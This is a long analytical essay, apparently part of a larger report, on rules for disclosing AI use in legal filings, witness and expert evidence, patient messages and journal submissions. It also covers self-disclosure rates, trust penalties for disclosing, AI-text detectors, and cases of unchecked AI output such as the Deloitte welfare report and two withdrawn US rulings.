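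New York's written record is a useful addition to the English approach. If a lawyer's brief cites twelve cases and one turns out to be invented, a record showing that she looked up the other eleven makes an honest mistake more believable, and a missing record makes it less believable. The judge needs to read the record only if something goes wrong.

Canada's experience suggests that a duty to declare AI use may produce few declarations. In December 2023 the Federal Court of Canada began requiring a declaration in the first paragraph of any filing with AI-generated content. In May 2024 it exempted cases where AI only criticised a person's text or suggested changes to it, and the person made the changes herself. The court reportedly received only a handful of declarations in 2024, out of many thousands of filings. Lawyers used AI less then than they do now, so part of the reason is probably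 that they had less to declare. But a judge who sees no declaration still can't tell whether a filing has no AI-generated content or the lawyer failed to declare it.

The English approach is hard to apply to people who represent themselves. They must not knowingly mislead the court, but the first premise is much weaker for them because they have no professional duties or regulator and may not be able to tell a real case from an invented one. The working group thought a declaration might at least alert a judge that the material could be wrong, though people might ignore the requirement. It reached no settled view, since these litigants were outside its remit, and the final report calls for urgent work on guidance. Meanwhile, under their own October 2025 guidance, judges in England and Wales should ask what checks the person made if a chatbot seems to have written a document.

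### Why witnesses are different

The working group wanted witnesses of fact to make the declaration to ensure that they give evidence in their own words. English courts had that principle long before chatbots, because lawyers also improve witness statements. Dolan and Hill point out that witnesses don't have to type their own statements. Police officers routinely write down what a witness tells them, and lawyers may suggest topics that the witness left out. The statement must still be the witness's own account, uninfluenced by whoever wrote it down.

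*R v Gibson*, a criminal case from September 2026, is an extreme example of what can go wrong. A police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". He or she quoted the sentencing guideline and told the model to aim for the highest sentence and to make the judge weep. The sentencing judge recognised the result as rhetoric and relied only on two facts that the victim had mentioned. The Court of Appeal therefore did not change the sentence on this point, but it called the officer's conduct "deplorable".

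The statement drew on what the victim had said, so checking it against the transcript might not have revealed many falsehoods. It was objectionable because a court reads a victim's statement to learn how the crime affected her, and this one had the emphasis a police officer had asked for. The officer could have done the same by hand, as Dolan and Hill recognise, but a model made it quick.

New South Wales already makes a similar distinction between evidence and argument. Its Supreme Court requires a witness statement to include a statement that AI was not used to generate its content. For written arguments, it requires the author to verify that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant.

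The word "influenced" is a problem in the English recommendation. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports concern among lawyers that even routine preparation and research might count. Suppose the nurse asks a chatbot what symptoms usually follow a missed diagnosis, and then remembers that the patient mentioned one of them. She types every word of her statement herself. The chatbot's answer may have prompted a real memory or created a false one, and she can't tell which. She could sign the declaration only if it were read loosely, even though the chatbot's answer had affected the most important sentence in her statement.

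A declaration also would not cover what a witness does after making the statement. In a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court, the only prosecution witness had used AI to prepare for cross-examination, and had practice questions with suggested answers on a phone. The trial judge treated this as coaching and stopped the case. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. The witness had recorded an account for the police long before using AI, and the jury could compare the later answers with the AI documents. Ordinary coaching happens in private and leaves no such record. The appeal judges still wanted witnesses to be firmly discouraged from preparing this way.

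In February the working group proposed that the lawyer who prepared a trial statement should sign the declaration, but in October it recommended that the witness sign instead. That fits the idea that the evidence belongs to the witness, but solicitors usually draft these statements, and the nurse may not know what software her solicitor used on the notes. She could then honestly sign a false declaration. The victim in *Gibson* was no better placed to vouch for what the officer had typed into Copilot. It would be safer for the lawyer and the witness both to sign, each for the part they know about.

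The responsibility argument is stronger for translation. If a witness writes in Polish, the existing rules require a translator to certify the English version. The interim report asked whether anyone needs to inquire further once a translator has signed, even if a machine did the work. There is little reason to if the translator reads both languages, because she and the other side's translator can both check the English against the Polish original. The report also raised the possibility of accepting the output of a public translation tool without a human translator if the lawyer names the tool, since the other party could then run the original through it. A tool's name rarely has such a practical use in a legal argument.

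### What an expert would have to disclose

Unlike witnesses of fact, experts may use AI to produce part of their evidence, but they would have to explain how they used it. The interim report cites a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses, which found that 20% had used AI in that role. The group was concerned about fairness between experts as well as error. If one side's expert used a model to go through 10,000 pages and the other side's expert read them himself, the second can't properly challenge the first without knowing how the first used the model.

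The February proposal would have had experts name every tool. At a conference for expert witnesses in November, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who helped to lead the working group, described a different kind of declaration. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that she envisaged it might cover the method and confirm that AI was appropriate for the purpose, but would name the tool only in exceptional cases. This approach is better because opposing counsel can do much more with an account of which documents the model read and how the expert checked its answers than with the word "Copilot".

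If the hospital's analyst gave evidence about the cut-off, she would have to disclose that a model proposed it. She could leave out the grammar corrections if they had not changed her meaning. It is less clear whether she would have to disclose the summaries of the 40 studies. In February the group found it hard to see why using AI to research a subject or extract material from a mass of documents should always need disclosure. But a summary that misses a finding can change an expert's opinion, and the October test would cover that because it refers to influence on the substance. She should probably disclose the summaries and state how many she compared with the originals.

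Smith urged experts not to wait for the rule. She warned that those who fail to disclose properly may face searching questions in cross-examination. The main risk, she said, is that experts let a model form their opinions and lose their independent judgement. She also advised them to discuss any intended use of AI with their instructing solicitors before starting work, and to check that no intellectual property, data protection or regulatory problem rules it out.

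### What lawyers owe their clients

Unlike the judge, clients can't easily check their lawyer's argument. They also pay for the time it took, have shared confidential information, and chose the lawyer for her judgement. A lawyer who need not disclose her AI use to the court may therefore still need to disclose it to her clients.

Five days after New York's courts issued their guide, the New York State Bar Association approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The guidelines cover communication, disclosure and consent together, and candor to courts separately. They also distinguish "material" and "consequential" uses of AI from other uses. Katz reports in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (2026) that the association hopes the guidelines will help keep humans in control of legal decisions. They are guidance, and lawyers'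 binding duties come from the state's Rules of Professional Conduct.

In Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), the American Bar Association recommended that lawyers tell clients about AI use in certain situations rather than every time. A lawyer should answer honestly if the client asks. She needs informed consent before putting the client's confidential information into a tool that might expose it, and a standard contract clause isn't enough. She should also consult the client if the model's output will influence a significant decision in the case, such as whether to settle, or if using AI affects the basis of her fee.

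Each of these duties matches something the client relies on besides the text. Fees are the simplest example. If a model drafts in ten minutes what used to take five hours, a client who pays by the hour has an interest in knowing, while the judge who reads the finished document has no comparable interest. *New York Bar Tells Lawyers*, an article by the software vendor Captain Compliance, summarizes the New York guidelines as letting lawyers bill for time spent checking AI output but not for the time AI saved.

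The duty to consult about significant decisions is closest to the hospital's situation. A lawyer who asks a model for a case's chance of success and advises settlement on that basis uses the model much as the analyst used it for the cut-off. The client might accept the advice anyway, but she may want to know whether the lawyer agrees with the estimate and why. The hospital's managers are in the client's position. They can't look up the right cut-off as a judge can look up a case, so the analyst's acceptance of responsibility gives them less assurance than a lawyer's gives the court.

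### Two laws that waive disclosure after human review

Legislators have also used the responsibility argument. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. They must say in the message that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The law waives both requirements if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. It doesn't cover messages about appointments and bills.

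Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act covers AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the starting date. Whoever uses the AI must disclose that it generated or manipulated the text, with an exemption that has two parts. The text must have gone through human review or editorial control, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. (A separate exemption covers uses that the law authorises for fighting crime.)

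| | AB 3030 | Article 50(4), for text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must review | A licensed or certified health care provider | Any human reviewer, or an editorial process |
| What the reviewer must do | Read and review the message | Not specified |
| Who must take responsibility | Not specified | A person or organisation with editorial responsibility |
| What the reader learns after review | Nothing about the AI | Nothing about the AI |

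The Californian law is stricter than the European one about the reviewer but less strict about responsibility. This difference matters less for licensed doctors, who already answer to a professional board for what they send, and for newspapers, whose editors usually have some competence. But a company that publishes health advice could meet the European conditions with a reviewer who knows nothing about health.

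There is a good case for both waivers. A patient who asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her other tablets wants the right answer, and a doctor who has read the draft and agrees with it can give her that. The waiver also gives clinics a reason to have a doctor review drafts, which helps patients more than a notice would. If clinics had to label every message, those a doctor had carefully reviewed might carry the same warning as AI output that no one had read.

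Some messages, however, describe what the doctor did, such as "I have looked at your scan and I'm not worried." If a model drafted that message and the doctor approved the wording without opening the scan, the clinic owes no notice, because she has read and reviewed the message. Yet the patient is relying on something false. The sentence is closer to a witness statement than to a legal argument, and a single message can contain both kinds of statement.

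The European exemption would probably also cover the hospital report. Suppose the hospital publishes it to explain the new test to local people. Neither the analyst nor the hospital would have to label the two drafted sections, because the analyst reviewed them and the hospital takes editorial responsibility. The cut-off may not count as AI-generated text, since the analyst typed the sentence containing it. The hospital could therefore comply with the law without telling residents where the number came from.

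### When the review is nominal

Both waivers depend on someone really reviewing the text. A doctor with 60 drafts to approve in a morning can glance at each one and press send. It is debatable whether that counts as "read and reviewed", and the patient has no reason to question it because the waiver removes the notice that would have told her AI was involved. If patients trust labelled messages less, the clinic has a further reason to prefer a quick review to a notice. A separate difficulty is that people may miss a model's errors even when they try to catch them.

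The family case *Cornwall Council v M* shows that an expert witness's general assurance may be worth little. The court had commissioned an independent social worker to assess parents and relatives who might care for three children, two of whom had suffered severe physical abuse at home. According to the Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026), her first report did not mention AI. In her second, which answered questions, she said that she had used Copilot in a limited way and not for her professional analysis, and that she had reviewed her reports and took full responsibility for them.

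Later reports still contained Copilot's remarks to her. One remark was that the new version was half the length and "more likely to withstand cross-examination". Anyone who had read the report properly would almost certainly have removed that. The judge did not object to her using the software for transcription, grammar and spelling. But he concluded that AI had influenced a significant part of the evidence, and he could not give it much weight.

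She was a qualified professional who had signed the report and explicitly accepted responsibility, so she had met the formal conditions of the responsibility argument. She had even disclosed some AI use. The court discovered the problem only because she carelessly left the remarks in. Someone who deleted them and checked nothing else would have produced an equally unreliable report that looked fine.

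The judge also noted that existing rules, which require experts to account for any third party's involvement in a report, could apply to AI. Under that reading, experts already have to explain the model's part, and no new law is needed.

A lawyer's argument is less exposed to nominal review because the opposing lawyer is paid to find its mistakes. The social worker's reports had some of the same protection, since the other parties' lawyers could question her. A patient reading a message at home has nobody to look for mistakes on her behalf, and neither does a hospital that commissions a single report. Having someone responsible still helps them after a mistake comes to light, and may get the patient compensation, but by then she has already been given the wrong advice.

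Legislators could keep the waivers and make nominal review riskier by requiring a record of who reviewed the text, when, and what they checked it against. A doctor who had to record that she compared a draft with the patient's chart would either open the chart or make a specific false statement. Keeping this record would be too much work for a message about sunscreen. For a change of dose, or a cut-off that determines who is examined further, it would add little to the work the signatory is already supposed to do.

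## Why AI use goes undisclosed: reputation, memory and weak detection

Disclosure rules rely on self-reporting, and few authors who submit to medical journals report any AI use. BMJ Group, a British medical publisher, began requiring authors to answer questions about AI in April 2024. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) found that 5.7% of 25,114 research manuscripts submitted to 49 of the publisher's journals that year disclosed AI use. The JAMA Network started asking in August 2023. MedPage Today's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports that 3.3% of the more than 105,000 manuscripts the network received from then until the end of October 2025 disclosed AI use, though the rate rose from 1.7% to 6.0% over the period.

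Some of the other authors presumably used no AI. Some kept quiet to protect their reputations, and some forgot what a model had done or thought the rule didn't cover it.

### How big is the gap?

In earlier surveys, between 28% and 76% of researchers said they used AI. Those figures aren't directly comparable with the 5.7%, because they are shares of researchers, while the journals' figure is a share of manuscripts. Someone who has tried a chatbot once may count as a user even if she wrote her next ten papers without it. If 60% of researchers used AI, each on one paper in five, the chance that a given researcher used it on a given paper would be only 12%.

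Medical papers have many authors, though, which pushes the figure back up. The BMJ manuscripts had nearly nine on average. If each of nine authors independently had a 12% chance of using AI, there would be a 68% chance (1 − 0.88⁹) that at least one did. Disclosure should therefore be more common on manuscripts with more authors. But each additional author lowered the odds of disclosure by about 1%, according to the team's conference abstract, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*. One likely reason is that the submitting author answers for everyone and doesn't know what the others did.

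Weaver and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which most researchers used AI and about a third said they had never disclosed it when publishing. Some of that third may have used it only for tasks their journals exempt from disclosure.

For *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles published in *JAMA Network Open* between January 2022 and March 2025. It flagged 195 as containing more than 10% AI-generated text, and only six of those (3.1%) acknowledged AI help with the writing. The share of articles flagged rose from zero in the first month to 11.3% in the last.

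The 3.1% disclosure rate is approximate because the detector makes mistakes. Before chatbots were popular, when hardly anyone could have used one, it flagged up to 2.2% of a month's articles. If 1% of all articles were false alarms, they would account for about 73 of the 195 flagged, and the disclosure rate among real cases would rise to about 5%. The detector also missed nine of the 15 articles whose authors disclosed AI help with writing, perhaps because AI had written less than a tenth of the text, and it would have missed similar undisclosed use too. Some of the flagged authors broke no rule, because the study starts more than a year and a half before the JAMA Network required disclosure.

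In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) searched the methods sections and acknowledgments of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, or about 0.1%. By early 2025 the rate had reached 0.43%, but their statistical estimate of AI content was about 40 times as high. That estimate applies to large groups of papers and can't identify individual ones. It also can't separate polishing from drafting, so it includes help that many journals don't ask about. The search would have missed anything disclosed in a cover letter.

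AI policies seem to have made little difference. AI content grew at about the same rate in journals with and without one. Journals with AI policies published two-thirds of the disclosures, but they also made up about 70% of the journals. He and Bu caution that some of the policies may have been too new to have an effect.

Computer scientists disclose far more. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found disclosures in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. ICLR's disclosure rule covered even grammar corrections, and the organisers threatened to reject papers that broke it. Researchers who submit to ICLR also work on AI and may be less embarrassed about using it. The study can't show which of these factors mattered most.

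Almost all the ICLR disclosures (96.5%) mentioned editing the paper. Only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data, although the 109 computer scientists surveyed for the same study considered it the most important use to disclose. Authors may rarely have used AI to generate data, or they may have done so without disclosing it.

A high disclosure rate doesn't prove candour either. The same three-paragraph statement, which a detector classified as AI-generated, appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. It describes a model that refined the language and had no part in the ideas, methods or analysis. That may be true of many of the papers, but the authors evidently didn't base the statement on what they had done.

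### What disclosing costs

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, in which people consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that AI had helped with grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Participants who often used AI themselves reacted the same way. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a hospital can't protect its analysts from this loss just by requiring them all to disclose.

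Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, report four experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to think them less competent and less motivated for using AI at work, and they were right. An earlier poster by the same researchers, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), describes a hiring task with real incentives in which participants who didn't use AI were less likely to hire candidates who did.

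Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, had 1,026 engineers review identical code. Those who believed another engineer had written it with AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower. Code written with AI is weaker evidence of an engineer's skill than code written alone, so a somewhat lower rating makes sense. But the drop was larger for women and older workers, which the quality of the code can't explain.

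Disclosure doesn't always reduce trust. *Man vs. machine*, an experiment with research blogs in eleven countries, found that participants did not distrust AI-generated text when they knew its origin. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked readers with expertise in machine learning to judge scientific abstracts, and disclosure increased their trust. It stopped them from speculating about who had written the abstract, so they judged the text itself.

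The results may differ because readers make different assumptions when a writer says nothing. Akpinar and colleagues' expert readers already suspected AI, so disclosure had little room to change their judgment. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, tested public health messages on 1,500 people who did not suspect it. Disclosing AI at the start made the messages less credible, and readers retained 17% less of the information. If this explanation is right, the penalty for disclosure should fall as more people come to assume that professionals use AI. It may fall slowly, or not at all, where readers value a personal voice. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) found that readers rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had helped with it, and that several attempts to reduce the effect failed.

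People who want to be honest about using AI must also decide how much detail to give. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of news readers, found that trust fell after detailed disclosures but not after one-line ones, although about two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed kind. For the hospital's analyst, "AI was used in preparing this report" may therefore be both the safest disclosure and the least useful. The hospital has a reason to want more detail, because readers in the study checked sources more often after either kind of disclosure, especially the detailed kind.

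Authors can't easily find out how journals will react to disclosure of AI use. At the JAMA Network, disclosure was more common among manuscripts that editors rejected, or authors withdrew, before review than among those that editors accepted or sent back for revision. Weaker manuscripts may be more likely to involve AI, so this doesn't show that editors penalized disclosure. Matsubara points out that authors may also fear the opposite reaction, because an editor who sees important data described in awkward English may wonder why they didn't use AI to fix it.

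Staying silent is also risky. In Long and colleagues' experiment, readers who learned only afterwards that AI had produced a message lost trust in the institution behind it, while those told at the start did not. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann likewise found that people are trusted less when their AI use is exposed than when they admit it.

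### Does silence pay?

A self-interested analyst would compare the certain loss from disclosing her AI use with the possible loss from staying silent. Let D be what she loses by disclosing, S what she loses if the hospital discovers her silence, and p the chance that it does. She can expect to lose less by staying silent whenever D is greater than p × S.

The numbers in this example are invented. The hospital might give her a further contract worth £20,000, and she thinks that admitting a model proposed the cut-off would lower her chance of getting it by ten percentage points. Disclosure therefore costs her £2,000 on average. If she says nothing and the hospital finds out, she will lose £50,000 of work, but she puts the chance of that at 2%. Silence therefore costs her £1,000 on average, half as much as disclosure.

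| Situation | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | £2,000 | 2% × £50,000 = £1,000 | Silence |
| The hospital doubles the sanction | £2,000 | 2% × £100,000 = £2,000 | Neither |
| The hospital also inspects the AI records of one report in 20 | £2,000 | 6.9% × £50,000 = £3,450 | Disclosure |
| The hospital reassures her, so that disclosure costs only two percentage points | £400 | 2% × £50,000 = £1,000 | Disclosure |

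(The 6.9% assumes that an inspection always reveals the omission. It is the chance that either the inspection or the original 2% risk catches her, 1 − 0.98 × 0.95.)

Some uses of AI are easier to detect than others. A reader might recognise a model's style in the two drafted sections, but nothing about the cut-off reveals that AI was involved. If the analyst thinks only of her own interests, she will disclose the drafting, which someone might notice anyway, and not mention AI's part in the cut-off. Because her report would then include a disclosure, the hospital would have less reason to ask whether she used AI elsewhere.

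People also tend to discover AI use through a mistake. Judges find out about AI in a court document because a case it cites doesn't exist, and the social worker in *Cornwall Council v M* left Copilot's remarks in her report. An analyst who checks the model's work carefully makes discovery less likely, so the threat of exposure gives her a stronger reason to check the work than to disclose the AI's contribution.

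People have even less reason to disclose AI use where the rules forbid it, because disclosing it means admitting a violation. The JAMA Network advises its peer reviewers not to put confidential manuscripts into AI models. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, found that only 0.9% of reviewers disclosed AI use even at the journal with the highest rate.

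Many professionals disclose AI use because they think they should, without working out the odds. But they compete for contracts with people who don't disclose, and by these figures each disclosure costs them money.

### What people forget

Even an analyst who wants to disclose everything may leave something out because they misremember what the AI contributed. In an experiment reported in *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka and colleagues), people produced ideas and wrote about them, sometimes alone and sometimes with AI. According to the summary in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026), a week later participants often misremembered whether they or the AI had produced particular ideas and sentences. They made the most mistakes when the work was mixed, such as when a person wrote up the AI's idea.

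The cut-off is mixed in this way. The model proposed 9, and the analyst then tested the number, discussed it with the hospital and typed the sentence recommending it. Three months later, she may remember the testing vividly but only vaguely remember the chat in which the number first appeared.

Confusion alone wouldn't make people under-report AI use, because a forgetful analyst could credit the model with her own idea as easily as she could take credit for the model's. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite Skulmowski's account of why the mistakes might favour the person. On this account, AI help makes a task feel easier, so people overestimate their own ability and notice the AI's contribution less when they think about the result.

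The postcard writers in Draxler and colleagues' study knew where the words came from but often presented themselves as the authors anyway. The researchers called this the "AI ghostwriter effect".

Both problems can affect an honest disclosure. Journals usually ask about AI at submission, when the first conversations with a model may be months old. The analyst will remember last week's grammar corrections. But the structure of her report grew out of a list of options she asked the model for on the first afternoon, and she may have forgotten that it came from a model. She may then leave it out and sincerely confirm that her disclosure is complete.

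### What detectors can catch

Journals have few ways to detect AI use that authors don't disclose. MedPage Today quotes Roy Perlis, who led the JAMA Network study: "We simply have to trust authors to be honest". Detectors have improved a great deal, and Desai and colleagues found that the best general models now recognise entirely AI-written texts with more than 90% accuracy. Partial AI contributions are much harder to detect.

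Most detectors give a text a score, and the user chooses the score above which to call it AI-written. Wolfrath and colleagues used a detector that estimates the probability that more than 10% of a text is AI-generated, and they flagged an article when that probability reached 50%. By that definition, a 20-page report with one AI-written page should pass. Light AI editing is even harder to detect because most of the words are the author's. Some newer tools estimate how heavily AI has edited a text instead of sorting texts into human and AI. That is more informative, but it doesn't show whether the editing did any harm, since a heavy edit may be harmless and deleting the word "perhaps" may make a claim too certain.

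Researchers at Stanford University collected complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit, from four American state courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) reports that one detector classified anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara County complaints as AI-written, depending on its settings. Legal writing is harder to classify because it has a narrow vocabulary and many standard phrases. Commercial detectors may also have had little legal text in their training data.

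To choose sensible settings, the researchers needed documents they knew involved AI, so they used filings that judges had criticised for citing fictitious cases, together with a set of controls. They then estimated the share of new complaints that resembled those filings more than they resembled complaints written before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara, the share rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar share in San Francisco and notes that the figures exclude debt collection cases.

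The researchers call their estimates conservative, and they probably are. A lawyer who has a model draft a complaint and then revises it thoroughly may leave few of the signs found in filings with invented cases. An estimate for a whole county can be useful, but it doesn't help a judge determine whether AI was used in a particular document.

Accusing individuals requires much greater accuracy. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts and 100 of them contain undisclosed AI-drafted sections. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others will flag 108 manuscripts, 18 of them wrongly, so one accusation in six would be false.

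The false accusations may fall more often on people writing English as a second language. A 2023 study by Liang and colleagues found detectors biased against them. Detectors have changed since then, but Wolfrath and colleagues still warn of the problem, as do He and Bu. Suppose 300 of the 900 innocent authors write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them but only 0.5% of the rest. The overall rate of false alarms is still 2%, so a journal that checked only that rate would miss that 15 of the 18 people wrongly accused are second-language writers.

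These authors also have more reason to use a model to polish their writing. If the journal exempts polishing from disclosure, a detector may correctly find AI in a manuscript whose author had nothing to disclose. An editor should treat a flag as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of a breach. KQED reports that the Stanford researchers expect detection to become harder as developers train models to imitate human writing.

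### Records, forms and universal declarations

Taking notes during the work is the simplest way to avoid forgetting how AI was used. The analyst could save her chats and add a line for each important use, such as "12 March: asked for a cut-off, got 9, tested it against patient data". This takes a minute and would let her write an accurate disclosure months later. The notes would also help her if a detector wrongly flagged her report.

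Unless somebody asks for them, a hospital analyst has no reason to keep notes on her AI use that might embarrass her, and she is safer deleting her chats. The hospital could require the notes in her contract, so that a missing record would itself be a breach.

A structured form can help authors remember how they used AI and show them which details to report to a journal. Ahmetoglu and colleagues built a form called DAISY that turns authors' answers about their AI use into a disclosure statement. They based it on the policies of 11 publishers, recent published papers and sessions with 11 academics. They had 31 authors write disclosure statements with and without it. The statements written with DAISY were 127 characters longer on average and met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness. Authors preferred being able to edit the generated text, and using the form did not make them less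 comfortable about disclosing.

Those results are promising, but a complete statement may still be false, and a form can't make authors disclose a use they are determined to hide. The extra 127 characters amount to only about 20 words, though that is enough to explain where the cut-off came from. The authors' comfort is also weak evidence of how readers will react. If hospital managers respond like the news readers who lost trust only after detailed disclosures, a better form could lead them to trust honest authors less.

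*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* proposes a standard disclosure with blanks where authors state which of the most important tasks they used AI for, which they did not, and how they checked the results. In the study's own disclosure, which follows this pattern, the researchers say they used Claude Code to write and edit software that sped up the extraction of disclosure statements, and that they checked all of the code by hand. A statement this specific is hard to copy into an unrelated paper. But the proposed list of mandatory tasks is short, and data analysis is only on the "recommended" list, so an author who did the minimum might still omit the cut-off.

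Universal declarations require everyone to answer a question about AI, so an author can't hide AI use without making a false statement. This raises the penalty for hiding it and may deter people who would omit a fact but not lie about it.

The BMJ and JAMA results show the limits of this approach, since both publishers already asked every author about AI use and very few disclosed any. In a published reply about the study, *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, the JAMA researchers suggest that authors disagree about which uses they should disclose. Listing examples beside the question would help with that, but it would do little about authors who understand the question and expect "no" to be the safer answer.

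When people choose not to disclose AI use, the hospital or journal has to make disclosure safer or concealment riskier. It could tell people before they start that it expects them to use AI and will judge them on how well they checked the output, which should make disclosure feel safer if they believe it. It could also ask a few randomly chosen authors for their records. Random selection avoids the extra suspicion that detectors cast on second-language writers, and it can uncover an AI-proposed number that no detector would find. But someone has to read the records, and an inspector who doesn't understand cut-off scores could read the whole chat without realising that the recommendation came from the model.

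## Disclosure and human oversight of AI-assisted decisions

If the analyst tells the hospital that a model proposed the cut-off, the hospital knows which number to check, but the number may still be wrong. Oversight means checking the model's output with enough time, knowledge and authority to correct or reject it. People can disclose AI output without checking it properly, as the social worker did with Copilot in *Cornwall Council v M*. They can also check AI output without disclosing it, or put their name to output they are unable to check.

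### Checked but undisclosed: Deloitte's report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its welfare compliance rules, for about A$440,000. Deloitte (2025) described its AI use in a letter to the Department of Finance. It had proposed analysing the system's code with a tool based on ChatGPT, and DEWR had agreed after seeing an account of the risks. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and an in-house chatbot, without DEWR's agreement, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations.

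The final report cited books that don't exist. In a query that DEWR (2025) released, a journalist pointed out that the report also quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. Deloitte maintains in its letter that staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors, but not all.

Three days before the report was due, a DEWR official sent Deloitte a list of broken links and missing page numbers in the footnotes, the kinds of mistakes people usually make. If she had known that a chatbot had completed the citations, she would have had a reason to check that the cited books existed as well.

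Deloitte was also slow to explain what had gone wrong. In its letter, it claimed that it had told DEWR the cause of the errors. DEWR replied that "at no point" had it heard that AI was responsible, according to correspondence released by DEWR (2025). HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports that Deloitte withdrew the claim ten days after making it. DEWR also asked for A$97,587.11 back, partly because Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte paid the refund. In an apology that October, Deloitte (2025) conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", which is hard to reconcile with its earlier assurance that staff had reviewed everything in line with policy.

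The corrected report has a new passage on AI in its methodology, but it covers only the code analysis that DEWR had approved, and nobody has blamed that analysis for the errors. The passage does not disclose the AI use that caused them.

Deloitte stands by its findings. Christopher Rudge, the academic who exposed the false references, noticed that the new version sometimes replaced one invented source with five or more real ones. That is worrying because it suggests someone wrote the claims first and looked for evidence afterwards.

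### Issued before anyone could check: two American rulings

In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with AI. The errors included misquoted state law, references to people who had no part in the case, and invented quotations, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

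Neals (2025) explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk in Mississippi had used Perplexity to help draft an order. Both judges blamed the release of early drafts that had skipped their usual rounds of review.

The judges had the skill and authority to catch these errors but not the opportunity, and Neals also didn't know there was any AI output to check. A signatory who relies on staff therefore needs them to disclose AI use within the office, whether or not the public is ever told.

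Neals already had an oral ban on using AI for research and drafting, and he put it in writing. Wingate now has a second clerk independently review every draft, and staff attach a printed copy of each case it cites. Wingate's remedy seems more reliable, because an intern who broke a spoken rule might also break a written one, but nobody can print a case that doesn't exist. It also works when staff hide their AI use, though it won't catch a misreading of a real case unless someone reads the printout. Other judges and law professors also oppose bans, but because they think courts have more to gain by embracing AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

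Judge Wingate at first called the mistakes "clerical" and refused to explain them. He acknowledged the AI use months later, after a senator wrote to him, according to Route Fifty's *Federal judge in Mississippi admits staff used AI to draft inaccurate order* (2025). Earlier disclosure would mainly have helped people with other cases before him, who had reason to wonder whether their orders were produced the same way. It would have helped the lawyers in this case less, because they had already spotted the errors, though they didn't know the cause.

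The Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) describes its interim guidance, which recommends that court staff independently verify all AI output. The guidance recommends only that they consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom.

### Decided by AI, or with its help

Data protection law treats fully automated decisions differently from those a person makes with a machine's help. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. An organisation may make such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. It must also disclose that the decision is automated and give meaningful information about the logic involved.

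Because of the word "solely", it might seem easy to avoid these duties by having a person approve whatever the machine proposes. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made a version of this harder in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her her score but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

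The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the refusal, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

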